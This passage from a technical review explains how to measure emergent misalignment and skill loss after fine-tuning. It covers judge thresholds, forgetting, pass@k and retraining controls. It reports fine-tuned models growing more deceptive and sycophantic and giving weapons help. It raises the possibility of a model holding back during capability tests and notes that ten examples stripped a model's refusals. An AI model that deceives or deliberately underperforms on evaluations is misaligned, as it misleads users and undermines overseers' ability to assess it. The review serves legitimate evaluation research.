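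Each model answered each remaining prompt ten times. Two language models from different companies then judged every answer, scoring it from 0 to 100 for behaviour and, separately, for coherence. An answer counted as coherent if it scored above 50 for coherence, and a coherent answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for behaviour. The misalignment rate $r$ is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned. The total number of coherent answers includes refusals of dangerous requests, where refusing is the right response, but excludes refusals of questions with a reference answer, because they give the judge nothing to compare.

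The fine-tuned model's rate is then set against the starting model's rate on the same prompts:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

The denominator is the *headroom*, the amount by which the rate could still rise. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every scored answer is now misaligned.

Suppose a model's rate of deception rises from 0.70 to 0.82 after fine-tuning. The increase is 0.12 and the headroom, the most the rate could have risen, is 0.30, so the shift is 0.12/0.30 = 0.40. If another behaviour rises from 0.02 to 0.14, the increase is also 0.12, but the headroom is 0.98, so the shift is only about 0.12.

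Dividing the change in a rate by the largest increase possible can reverse a ranking. Averaged over the datasets, deception by Google's Gemma-4-31B rose by 12.3 percentage points from a base rate of about 70%, which gave a shift of 0.425. Weapons help from Ministral-3-14B, made by the French company Mistral, rose by 16.4 points from a base rate of about 8%, which gave a shift of only 0.176. Both measures are valid, but readers need the raw rates to see what happened, and Domingues and colleagues publish both the rates and the shifts. The formula also treats increases and decreases differently. No increase can score above 1, but a fall from 0.70 to 0.10 scores −2, so one large improvement can cancel several deteriorations in an average.

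The average shift was 0.233 for the models trained on harmful or incorrect answers and −0.023 for their controls. Both groups were tested on the same prompts, so leading questions can't explain the difference. The largest shift among the controls was 0.275, for Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The other controls reused the prompts of the datasets they were paired with, but the secure code dataset shared fewer than 5% of the insecure code prompts. Some of the apparent effect of insecure code on Ministral may therefore come from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

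The two newest models barely changed, with average shifts of 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. This may be because the training had little effect on them, rather than because they resist emergent misalignment. Two of the datasets directly train hallucination and sycophancy, yet on these behaviours Gemma-4-31B shifted by only 0.010 and 0.053, and Qwen3.8-27B by essentially nothing, while the other six models shifted by between 0.22 and 0.995.

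These two models may not have learned the bad behaviour, which would leave nothing to spread. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B may have failed to learn it because their method adjusted the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. The check is coarse, because it relies on 23 hallucination questions and 71 sycophancy questions about subjects absent from the training data. Still, a developer who finds no change on unrelated tasks should first confirm that the model changed on the task it was trained for.

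### When skill falls at the same time

EMERGE also measures capability with science questions, school mathematics problems and instruction-following tests. A program can check the answers, so these tests don't need a judge. If the average score falls by more than 5 percentage points while misalignment rises, EMERGE flags the result as possibly confounded. Results from five of the eight models illustrate why the flag is useful and which questions it leaves unanswered.

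| Model | Change in capability (points) | Average misalignment shift | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.67 | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | 0.306 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.85 | 0.217 | −16.7 |

Ministral-3-14B lost the most capability and had the largest shift, so part of its shift may reflect lost skill. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability but shifted less than half as far, which suggests that losing about six points isn't enough on its own to produce a shift like Ministral's. We can't tell from this comparison how much of Ministral's shift came from lost skill, because the two models differ in many other ways and may have lost different skills despite similar average losses.

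Gemma-3-12B is a more useful comparison for Gemma-3-4B. It gained a little capability and shifted by almost exactly as much as the smaller model, so a shift of about 0.22 can occur without any measured capability loss. This makes capability loss a less likely explanation for Gemma-3-4B's shift, but doesn't rule it out.

A 5-point threshold does not reliably separate healthy models from damaged ones. On the 200 mathematics problems in EMERGE, 5 points is ten problems. An average across tests can also mask a large loss in one area. After training on incorrect legal advice, the models' scores fell by an average of 10.6 points on the science questions but only 0.3 on following instructions.

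Training on wrong mathematics answers lowered the score on the mathematics problems by 22.6 points. This was the largest loss, but Domingues and colleagues omit it from the capability score because they exclude any test whose subject appears in the training data. That makes sense for studying how misbehaviour spreads. A developer looking for a lost skill should start with that number, although it doesn't distinguish a model that can no longer do mathematics from one that has learned to give wrong answers.

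### Ignorance or disposition

The same ambiguity affects half of EMERGE's behaviours. For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, the judge compares each answer with a reference. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, it scores as misaligned whether it has forgotten the date or become more inclined to make things up.

Domingues and colleagues found that, across the fine-tuned models, larger falls in capability went with larger shifts in these behaviours, as the ignorance explanation predicts, but the link was weak. The correlations ranged from −0.27 for hallucination to −0.04 for discrimination. They also found that the models trained on bad answers shifted by 0.261 on average on these four behaviours and their matched controls by −0.023, while the two groups differed in capability by only 1.5 points.

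This makes a general loss of capability an unlikely explanation for most of the shift. It is weaker evidence against the loss of specific knowledge, because a model could forget many facts about history without doing worse at school mathematics. The controls learned from correct answers, so they can't show whether the false answers changed what the other models would say or what they took to be true.

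Prompts that contain the necessary information are better evidence. Half of the deception prompts state a fact and then pressure the model to deny it, so the model can answer honestly without remembering anything. The shift on those prompts was 0.400, close to the 0.451 on prompts about facts the model should already know. The discrimination prompts similarly describe two people without giving enough information to decide, for instance, which of them did something wrong, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Forgotten facts could not contribute to these shifts, though worse reading comprehension still could.

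### Answers that make no sense

Sometimes fine-tuning changes a model so much that the judge assesses its answers incorrectly. Two of the datasets used by Vishnubhotla and colleagues taught models to answer very briefly, with a single letter for multiple-choice science questions and "True" or "False" for questions about a passage. The models became more accurate at both tasks, but when given 1,840 safety questions, some of the models also answered with a single letter or word.

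Llama Guard, an automatic judge, marked many of these answers as unsafe. One Llama model replied "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, and the judge labelled the reply unsafe even though it contained no guidance. After training on the multiple-choice questions, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and from 6.8% to 35.8% for one with 8 billion.

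Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge had treated a lack of capability as a lack of safety. From the scores alone, a developer might have diagnosed a changed objective, since the models had improved at their task and were rated more harmful everywhere else. The models had at least stopped writing proper answers by default, but the experiment doesn't show whether a better prompt would have restored those answers.

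Training on true-or-false questions cut the smaller Qwen model's measured rate from 27.0% to 5.2%, but this apparent improvement, like the apparent deterioration, may not be real.

One precaution is to measure *perplexity*, which is high when a text is improbable according to another language model, as nonsense often is. Another is to rewrite the safety questions in the format that the model now uses, such as multiple choice. EMERGE instead has its judges score coherence, but they need enough context. If the user's last message was only "Are you sure?", a judge without the earlier conversation could mark a sensible short reply as incoherent.

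Removing incoherent answers helps, but it can also distort the rate of harmful answers. For example, a model might give 100 coherent answers before fine-tuning, 5 of them harmful. If fine-tuning turns 40 of the harmless answers into gibberish and changes nothing else, removing the gibberish raises the rate from 5% to 8.3% (5 in 60), although the model gives no more harmful answers than before. If the 5 harmful answers had turned into gibberish instead, the rate would have fallen to zero.

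This matters because the share of coherent answers fell for every model in EMERGE, in one case by 26.5 points. Domingues and colleagues therefore recalculated the shifts using only prompts where both the original and the fine-tuned model gave answers that could be scored. The new shifts correlated perfectly with the old ones, so the results don't seem to be due to differences in which prompts had scorable answers. But the check excludes prompts that the fine-tuned model answered only with nonsense, so it can't show how the model would have answered them coherently. A developer can limit the problem by also reporting harmful answers as a share of all answers, including nonsense.

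Researchers also use different rules for which answers to count. *Conditional misalignment* normally kept answers with a coherence score above 50, but raised the cut-off to 99 in one set of experiments. It also removed off-task answers, such as a block of code or a recipe in reply to a general question. These choices are reasonable, but they make its rates hard to compare with those in other papers.

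### The judge's settings

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how much such choices matter by scoring the same answers in several ways. The answers came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on unpopular tastes in art and music. As in EMERGE, an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored above 50 for coherence and had a low alignment score. They varied the judge, the way they read its score, and whether an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as low.

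| Judge | How they read the score | Misaligned if 30 counts | Misaligned if only scores below 30 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Single most likely score | 9.62% | 3.72% |
| GPT-4o mini | Average weighted by probability | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| GPT-5 mini | Single score | 12.87% | 8.02% |

The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% with no change in the model's behaviour. Whether a score of exactly 30 counts matters because judges tend to give round numbers, so many answers score exactly 30. An average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, almost never lands on exactly 30. For a model trained on bad legal advice, changing only whether 30 counts moved the rate from 26.87% to 42.00%.

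Comparisons are much more reliable when the judge, its instructions and the thresholds stay the same, so a developer should never take the "before" rate from a published paper and the "after" rate from a new test. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that varying the misalignment threshold from 50 to 90 changed the rates but not the pattern of change after fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of thresholds, and the order of their eight models hardly changed.

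Stable results can still be wrong if the judges share a mistake. In EMERGE, the two judges agreed with each other at 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but each agreed with a human's labels at only about 0.60. The human labelled a sample weighted towards difficult answers, but adjusting for that lowered the judges' measured agreement further. Using the same judge before and after fine-tuning doesn't cancel its mistakes if fine-tuning changes the style of the answers, as it did for the models that replied with a single letter.

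Evaluators also choose what the judge counts, such as refusals or harmful answers. A model can refuse less without doing more harm, since it can comply with an unsafe request by writing something useless. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a small Llama model gave fewer harmful answers after the fifth pass through the data than after the first, although it complied with more unsafe requests. Rao and colleagues' misaligned model gave harmful answers to harmless questions but showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests.

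Even the choice of unsafe questions can change whether a model appears safer after fine-tuning. After mathematics training, one of the Llama models tested by Vishnubhotla and colleagues was safer than before on one set of questions and less safe on another. A developer who picks the question set after seeing the results could support either conclusion.

### Harmless but unusual training data

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless art and music preferences. They also fine-tuned the same model on 200 correct, harmless answers that happened to mention things like manure or stool samples. Then they asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, 150 times each.

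Of the 918 coherent answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes, 54 (5.88%) counted as misaligned, compared with 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) from the other model. The rate cited from an earlier study, which trained on deliberately insecure code, was 4.01%. A misalignment rate of about 5% after suspect training is therefore weak evidence that harmful content caused the misalignment.

Gupta and colleagues leave open whether unfamiliar data weakened the model's safety training, damaged its skills or did something else. They also give no rate for the original Llama model, so fine-tuning may not have caused some of these answers. With only eight questions, one or two prompts could account for much of the total.

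The result still shows a weakness in ordinary matched controls. Correct financial advice is harmless and familiar to the model, whereas confidently wrong advice is harmful and unfamiliar. If only the model trained on wrong advice misbehaves, either the harmfulness or the unfamiliarity of the data could be responsible. Separating the two requires another control model, trained on data that is harmless but as unfamiliar as the suspect data. In reinforcement learning, a run in the same odd environment with a sound reward largely serves this purpose, because both models are trained on the same unfamiliar tasks.

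## Testing whether a skill is lost or only unused

A fair comparison can show that fine-tuning made a model worse at a task, but not whether the model has lost the skill or only stopped using it by default. Restoring a lost skill can take a lot of training, while one extra line in the prompt may bring back an unused one, so a developer should try to bring the skill out before planning a repair.

### How fine-tuning costs a model its skills

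A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on a new task can damage its performance on old ones. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. In language models the damage is usually partial. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences in 2022, the model got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Its developers called this an "alignment tax" and reduced the decline by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

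A developer who checks only one or two popular benchmarks can miss such losses. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) ran 28 benchmarks on seven models before and after fine-tuning them on legal or medical data. After fine-tuning on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about the same on tests of broad knowledge (up 0.4%) and instruction following (up 0.7%), but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

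Thede and colleagues sort their tests into three groups, which measure what a model can do with ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. This division is useful, but a benchmark with a fixed prompt can't guarantee ideal prompting, so a lower score in the first group is only a reason to investigate further. When they followed supervised fine-tuning with preference training, the models recovered some of their earlier performance, which suggests that part of the missing skill had been unused rather than lost.

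Sometimes a score changes mainly because the model presents its answers differently. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model that covers English and eight Indic languages with reinforcement learning. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by about 35 points. The model put 55.2% of its final answers in the expected box before training and 91.6% afterwards, while its accuracy on boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. Boxing more answers accounts for about 95% of the gain.

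A model that lost the habit of boxing its answers could therefore drop more than 30 points without getting any worse at mathematics. (Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed answers, so we don't know how many of them were right.)

Specialising too closely in the training task does a different kind of damage. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a game in which the player combines four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in one of the tests. The model had learned the answer format by the 50th saved checkpoint. Its performance under the changed rule peaked at about the 140th, then got steadily worse while its performance under the original rule kept improving. Its loss on held-out problems with the original rule also kept falling,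 so the usual check for overfitting would have missed the decline.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward based only on success or failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested every model on six benchmarks unrelated to its training.

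The models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old skills than those trained with supervised fine-tuning to the same performance on the new task. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in other skills. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when testing separate reasoning skills in Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning left a fairly even profile across skills, while supervised fine-tuning could raise one skill, such as calculation, and push others, such as listing every possible case, below their starting level.

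Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the fine-tuned model $\pi$, measured on prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_0(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

This version averages over the original model's answers, whereas the penalty commonly used in training averages over the new model's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested it most thoroughly on a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones. When they trained the network further on the digits alone, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothes. For the language models the figure was 71%. Measures of how far the weights had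 moved explained at most 58%, even in the small network.

They think reinforcement learning has this advantage because it is *on-policy*, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written. Training makes some of those answers more likely and others less likely, so the model tends to settle on good answers it already gave fairly often. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever answers the developer supplies, however unlikely the model was to give them.

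Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time and has two correct methods, which it uses 30% and 10% of the time. If we throw away the wrong answers, the two methods make up 75% and 25% of the rest. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one is the closest to the original model, with a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.4)$, or about 0.92, averaged over the new answers. If the developer's examples all use the rarer method, a model that copies them perfectly has a KL divergence from the original of $\ln(1/0.1)$, or about 2.30.

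Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct solution. The proof uses the average over new answers, which predicted forgetting in the small network almost as well as the other version did (93% and 96%). They also directly calculated the closest correct solution for the small network and used it as the target for supervised fine-tuning. That network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so the advantage seems to come from which answers a model learns, not from reinforcement learning itself.

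### How far to trust KL divergence

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and that on-policy data is the main reason. In one comparison, supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge questions raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points with no average drop on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs.

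But in their experiments the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which means a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, so their 71% isn't exactly comparable, but the gap is large. Chen and colleagues' results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model suggest some reasons for the gap.

| Training | KL, general knowledge | Points lost elsewhere | KL, arithmetic puzzles | Points lost elsewhere |
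|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on its own earlier answers | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Supervised, on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1254.7 | 24.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |

On each task, reinforcement learning produced the smallest KL divergence from the original model and the least forgetting. Of the two supervised runs, though, the one with the larger divergence caused slightly less forgetting. KL divergence is an even worse predictor across tasks, because reinforcement learning on the puzzles produced a larger divergence than either supervised run on general knowledge but caused no forgetting. Pooling tasks with such different scales would weaken the correlation even if KL divergence predicted forgetting well within each task.

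*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that higher KL divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on another. Each combination of model and task had only six data points, so neither pattern is well established.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer a reason why the measure might fail. They trained models that handle both images and text on several recent reasoning tasks in turn, and reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. They argue that forgetting depends on how much the model's behaviour changes on the *old* tasks, and that KL divergence on the new task is a fair substitute only when old and new tasks are similar. They prove a limit on the loss:

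$$|\text{change in old-task reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token on old-task prompts, measured along the old model's answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 1,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the average reward can change by at most about 0.22. At 0.002 per token the limit reaches 1, the full range of the reward, so it rules nothing out. The formula shows the right place to measure divergence, but its limit is too loose to give much reassurance for long answers.

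KL divergence on the new task is most useful for choosing between runs on that task. If two checkpoints perform equally well, the one that diverged less from the original model has probably forgotten less and is worth testing first. A sudden rise in divergence during training is a good reason to run the skill tests then. But the divergence doesn't show which skill has got worse, and testing is still necessary when it is low. A developer who has prompts from the old tasks can measure the divergence on those too, though it may be simpler to use them to test the old skills directly.

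### Training on another model's answers

Unfamiliar training answers cause more forgetting. Experiments on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models have tested several explanations for this in one common case, in which a developer trains a "student" model on general chat answers written by a different model. The students mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and instruction following, but some got much worse at competition mathematics, which takes long chains of reasoning.

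Qwen students also got worse after learning from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models, so imitating a weaker model does not explain the decline by itself. Nor does improbable training text alone, since lists of three-digit numbers were more improbable for the student than the chat answers and did much less harm. When the researchers tied the other model's answers to a label in the prompt, the students got worse only when that label was present, whereas simply adding noise to the weights should have made them worse everywhere.

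The best explanation is that the student picks up a style of reasoning it can't use well. A little training on chat answers that the student had written before the damage usually restored most of its performance, even though those answers were unrelated to the mathematics tests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered less fully when the training had changed all of its weights.

This doesn't explain all forgetting. A model's own earlier answers are in a familiar style, yet training on them still lowered a Llama model's score by 34.6 points in the table above. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task.

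### Clearer instructions and worked examples

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. It makes sense to start with methods that give the model little help and move to stronger ones only if those fail. A clear instruction gives the model almost nothing to learn from. Worked examples add some information, repeated sampling adds many chances to be right, and retraining changes the model itself. Codex's developers accepted success after prompting or light fine-tuning as evidence of capability, but that evidence becomes weaker the more help a model gets.

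Evaluators should give the earlier checkpoint the same help as the fine-tuned model. If a better prompt raises the fine-tuned model's score from 40% to 60% and the earlier checkpoint's from 70% to 90%, the gap is still 30 points, so the original prompt does not account for any of it.

Clearer instructions should specify whatever the grader requires, such as the language, the length and where to put the final answer. They can also include a request for step-by-step reasoning if the model has started giving answers without it. Trying several wordings helps, including some unlike the fine-tuning prompts. Kotha and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, proposed that a fine-tuned model can treat an old task as the one it was recently trained on, and that a carefully chosen prompt can correct this.

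Next, the developer puts a few solved problems in the prompt. These show the model the format and the level of detail, but they may also show it how to do the task. The developer should therefore give the same examples to a model that never had the skill. If that model improves just as much, the examples are probably teaching the task.

In the experiments on other models' answers, the researchers gave a damaged Qwen model the opening of a solution that the original Qwen had written and let it continue. They gave the same openings to Llama models, because part of a good solution would help almost any model. The damaged Qwen improved much faster than the Llama models as the openings grew longer, which suggests that the openings were returning it to a way of reasoning it already had.

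### Repeated sampling

A model may still be able to solve a problem but do so rarely. To measure this, a developer samples many answers to the same problem and calculates *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$, without picking any twice, are all wrong. Suppose a fine-tuned model gets 2 answers right out of 20. For $k = 1$, the result is $1 - 18/20 = 0.10$. For $k = 10$,

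$$\text{pass@}10 = 1 - \frac{\binom{18}{10}}{\binom{20}{10}} = 1 - \frac{43{,}758}{184{,}756} \approx 0.76$$

If the earlier checkpoint got 18 out of 20, its pass@1 is 0.90 and its pass@10 is 1. The gap between the models is then 0.80 at pass@1 but only 0.24 at pass@10. The fine-tuned model can still reach a correct answer on this problem, but has mostly become less likely to give one. The fine-tuned model is still much worse for a user who gets one attempt.

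A developer needs to test many problems, because 20 attempts at one problem provide little evidence. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all 20 attempts about 12% of the time. The sampling settings also matter, since extra attempts add almost nothing when the model is set to give nearly the same answer every time.

Repeated sampling can reveal a decline before a skill seems lost. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) studies problems that a model masters and then partly forgets within a single run of reinforcement learning. A fall from eight correct answers in eight to five in eight is a clear warning, but a single attempt would still succeed more often than not. Reinforcement learning already generates several answers to each training prompt, so a developer can track the success rate on each prompt without extra sampling.

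*Mirage or Method?* uses pass@k before reinforcement learning to measure whether a pretrained model can already do the task. Many surprising results, such as models improving when the reward has nothing to do with correctness, appeared only when the model already had a high pass@k. If a skill comes back under a reward like that, the model probably already had it before that training.

Guessable answers can make pass@k meaningless. On a question with four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so its pass@10 is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 0.94. With true-or-false questions it is above 0.99. Problems whose answers are small whole numbers are also guessable, though less so. A developer can ask for free-form answers, run code against thorough hidden tests, or read the working behind a sample of the correct answers. They can also compare the result with the score from random guessing,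 or from a weak model given the same number of attempts.

### Brief retraining

If prompts and sampling both fail to bring out the skill, the developer can briefly retrain a copy of the model on the old task and check whether it picks up the skill faster than a comparable model that never had it.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues ran this comparison in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small language models that wrote children's stories. The models had learned to include a plot twist on request. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they used a model that had never seen stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, as judged by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

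| Steps of retraining | Fine-tuned with twists filtered out | Fine-tuned with filtering and randomisation | Never learned twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 81% | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 81% | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 82% | 75% | 81% |

Before retraining, the model in the middle column looked exactly like the control. After 30 steps it wrote nearly twice as many stories with twists as the control, but by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore suggest that the skill was gone. Nearly all the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/16, so the samples may have been tiny. The models' training loss is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, and the controls' loss never fell as low.

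Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning often leaves a skill in place and adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses it. In small models trained to count letters, removing 5 to 15 neurons could restore the original skill. Higher learning rates did more lasting damage. Because these models were tiny and their tasks artificial, the results show that a wrapper can form but don't establish that one forms whenever a large model gets worse.

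The retraining test is most convincing when the retraining can't teach the model the answers it is tested on. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

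Zheng and colleagues checked whether the model had lost the old facts by retraining it on questions about half of the old material and testing it on the other half. Learning one invented person's birthday doesn't help it guess another's, so the model could do well only if it still had the facts. Its accuracy on the second half recovered to nearly 100% when they did this early in the new training, and to 96% at the end. They call this apparent loss *spurious forgetting*. A skill such as debugging is harder to test this way because practice on one bug helps with others, so the developer still needs the control model.

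In another of their experiments, ten training examples were enough to stop a Llama chat model refusing harmful requests, and ten examples of refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. The first ten had clearly not erased what the model learned in safety training. Still, refusing a request takes little skill, and without a control we can't tell how quickly a model with no safety training would have learned to do it.

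Some hidden knowledge comes back without any training meant to restore it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, with a separate set of possible answers for each group. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's set. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then began to decline slowly.

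They traced the collapse to a shift that moved the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The shift hid the first group's facts but left the differences between them mostly intact, and it partly reversed once the model had learned the new facts individually. The slow decline came from changes to individual facts that built up over time. A developer who tested only at the lowest point would greatly overestimate how much the model had lost.

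A suitable control is hard to find for a modern language model, because pretraining covers almost every common skill. A rough substitute is to invent a skill of similar difficulty, such as using a made-up programming library, and measure how quickly the earlier checkpoint learns it. The developer should train all the models on the same examples at the same learning rate, and test them often in the first few hundred steps on problems that were not in the retraining data.

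### Recovering skills after reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, but a few recent studies have recovered skills that models appeared to lose in reinforcement learning. In a later round of training, Raj and colleagues rewarded a version of their multilingual model based on another language model's judgement of its answers. Its score for extracting answers from a passage in an Indic language fell from 50.4 to 17.7. They then trained it without a reward to match the next-token probabilities of the checkpoint from before that round. After 20 steps, the score had risen to 47.1.

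Such a small number of steps probably didn't teach the skill from scratch, although there was no control model to confirm this. The model may have kept most of the skill all along. The score, F1, measures how closely an answer's words match a short reference answer, so a correct answer inside a long paragraph scores badly. Raj and colleagues suggest that the judge may have preferred fuller answers, but they did not measure this. If they are right, an instruction to copy only the relevant words might have recovered much of the score without retraining.

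*ACLArena* (2026) reports a similar recovery in a model that had learned to use a search tool and then got worse at it while training on other tasks. The researchers again had the model write its own answers and trained it towards the probabilities that a search specialist assigned to each token. The model regained the skill and outperformed the specialist. The repair worked well, but it is harder to interpret as a test, because the model probably learned something new as well as recovering the old skill.

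Reinforcement learning can sometimes serve as the retraining. In the card game, Jin and colleagues used it to restore performance that the Llama model had lost during supervised fine-tuning, though never above its earlier peak. This worked only when they started from a checkpoint between about the 420th and the 1,200th. They attribute this to the balance of rewards, since a model needs a reasonable mix of successes and failures to learn from. If reinforcement learning fails on a model that almost never succeeds, the skill may still be there, and training on a few supervised examples would be a better test.

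Retraining can also damage other skills. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on one problem at a time. Retraining on the first problem raised its success there from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16, but its success on a group of problems it had already mastered fell from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. The developer should keep the suspect model unchanged for later tests and check the other skills of any retrained copy that seems to have recovered.

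### When nothing brings the skill back

If a skill returns easily, the model had not lost it, but this doesn't show why the model wasn't using it. Possible reasons include a formatting habit, an exploit or a changed objective.

Failure to recover a skill is stronger evidence that the skill is lost if the same methods work on a model known to have a hidden skill. A developer can make such a model by training a copy of the earlier checkpoint to give wrong answers on the task, then check whether the methods recover the right ones. If they work on the copy but not on the model being tested, and that model relearns the task no faster than one that never had the skill, the developer can reasonably treat the skill as lost and plan more training on the task.

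Even then, some of the knowledge may remain in the weights. Palit and colleagues also trained OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model, on new facts about real products. Its recall of older facts kept falling even after it had learned every new fact. But when they removed the largest direction of change from each of the model's main weight matrices, most of the old facts came back. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. Reading a model's activations directly can also sometimes reveal knowledge that prompting misses.

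A model might also hold back during the test, so the retraining method matters. Reinforcement learning won't work if the model consistently avoids good answers, but supervised training on correct answers doesn't require the model to produce them first. Those answers often have to come from another model, and training on them can damage the tested model's reasoning. If the developer still has the earlier checkpoint, correct answers from it are a better choice.

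## Checking whether errors are scattered or consistent

Repeated sampling can bring out a hidden skill, and it also shows how a model fails. A model that has lost a skill tends to make varied mistakes, while one with a shifted objective tends to reach the same kind of wrong outcome each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring this difference by asking a model the same question many times, splitting its error into a consistent part and a scattered part, and reporting the scattered part as a share of the total.

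They call this share "error-incoherence". It is unrelated to the coherence scores that judges give to single answers, so "variance share" is a less confusing name here.

### Splitting an error in two

For a multiple-choice question, write each sampled answer as a list $f$, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let $y$ be the same list for the correct answer, and $\bar{f}$ the average of all the samples. With squared errors, known as the Brier score,

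$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y - \bar{f}\|^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar{f} - f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The bias (strictly, the bias squared) is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and the variance is how far individual answers are from that average.

Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly in 3 of 30 samples. The first picks the same wrong option the other 27 times. Its average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) and the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), so its bias is $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$. Its variance is 0.18, so its variance share is 0.18/1.80 = 0.10. The second model picks each of the three wrong options 9 times. Its bias is 1.08, its variance is 0.72 and its variance share is 0.40. Both models have a total error of 1.80, but the first is much more consistent.

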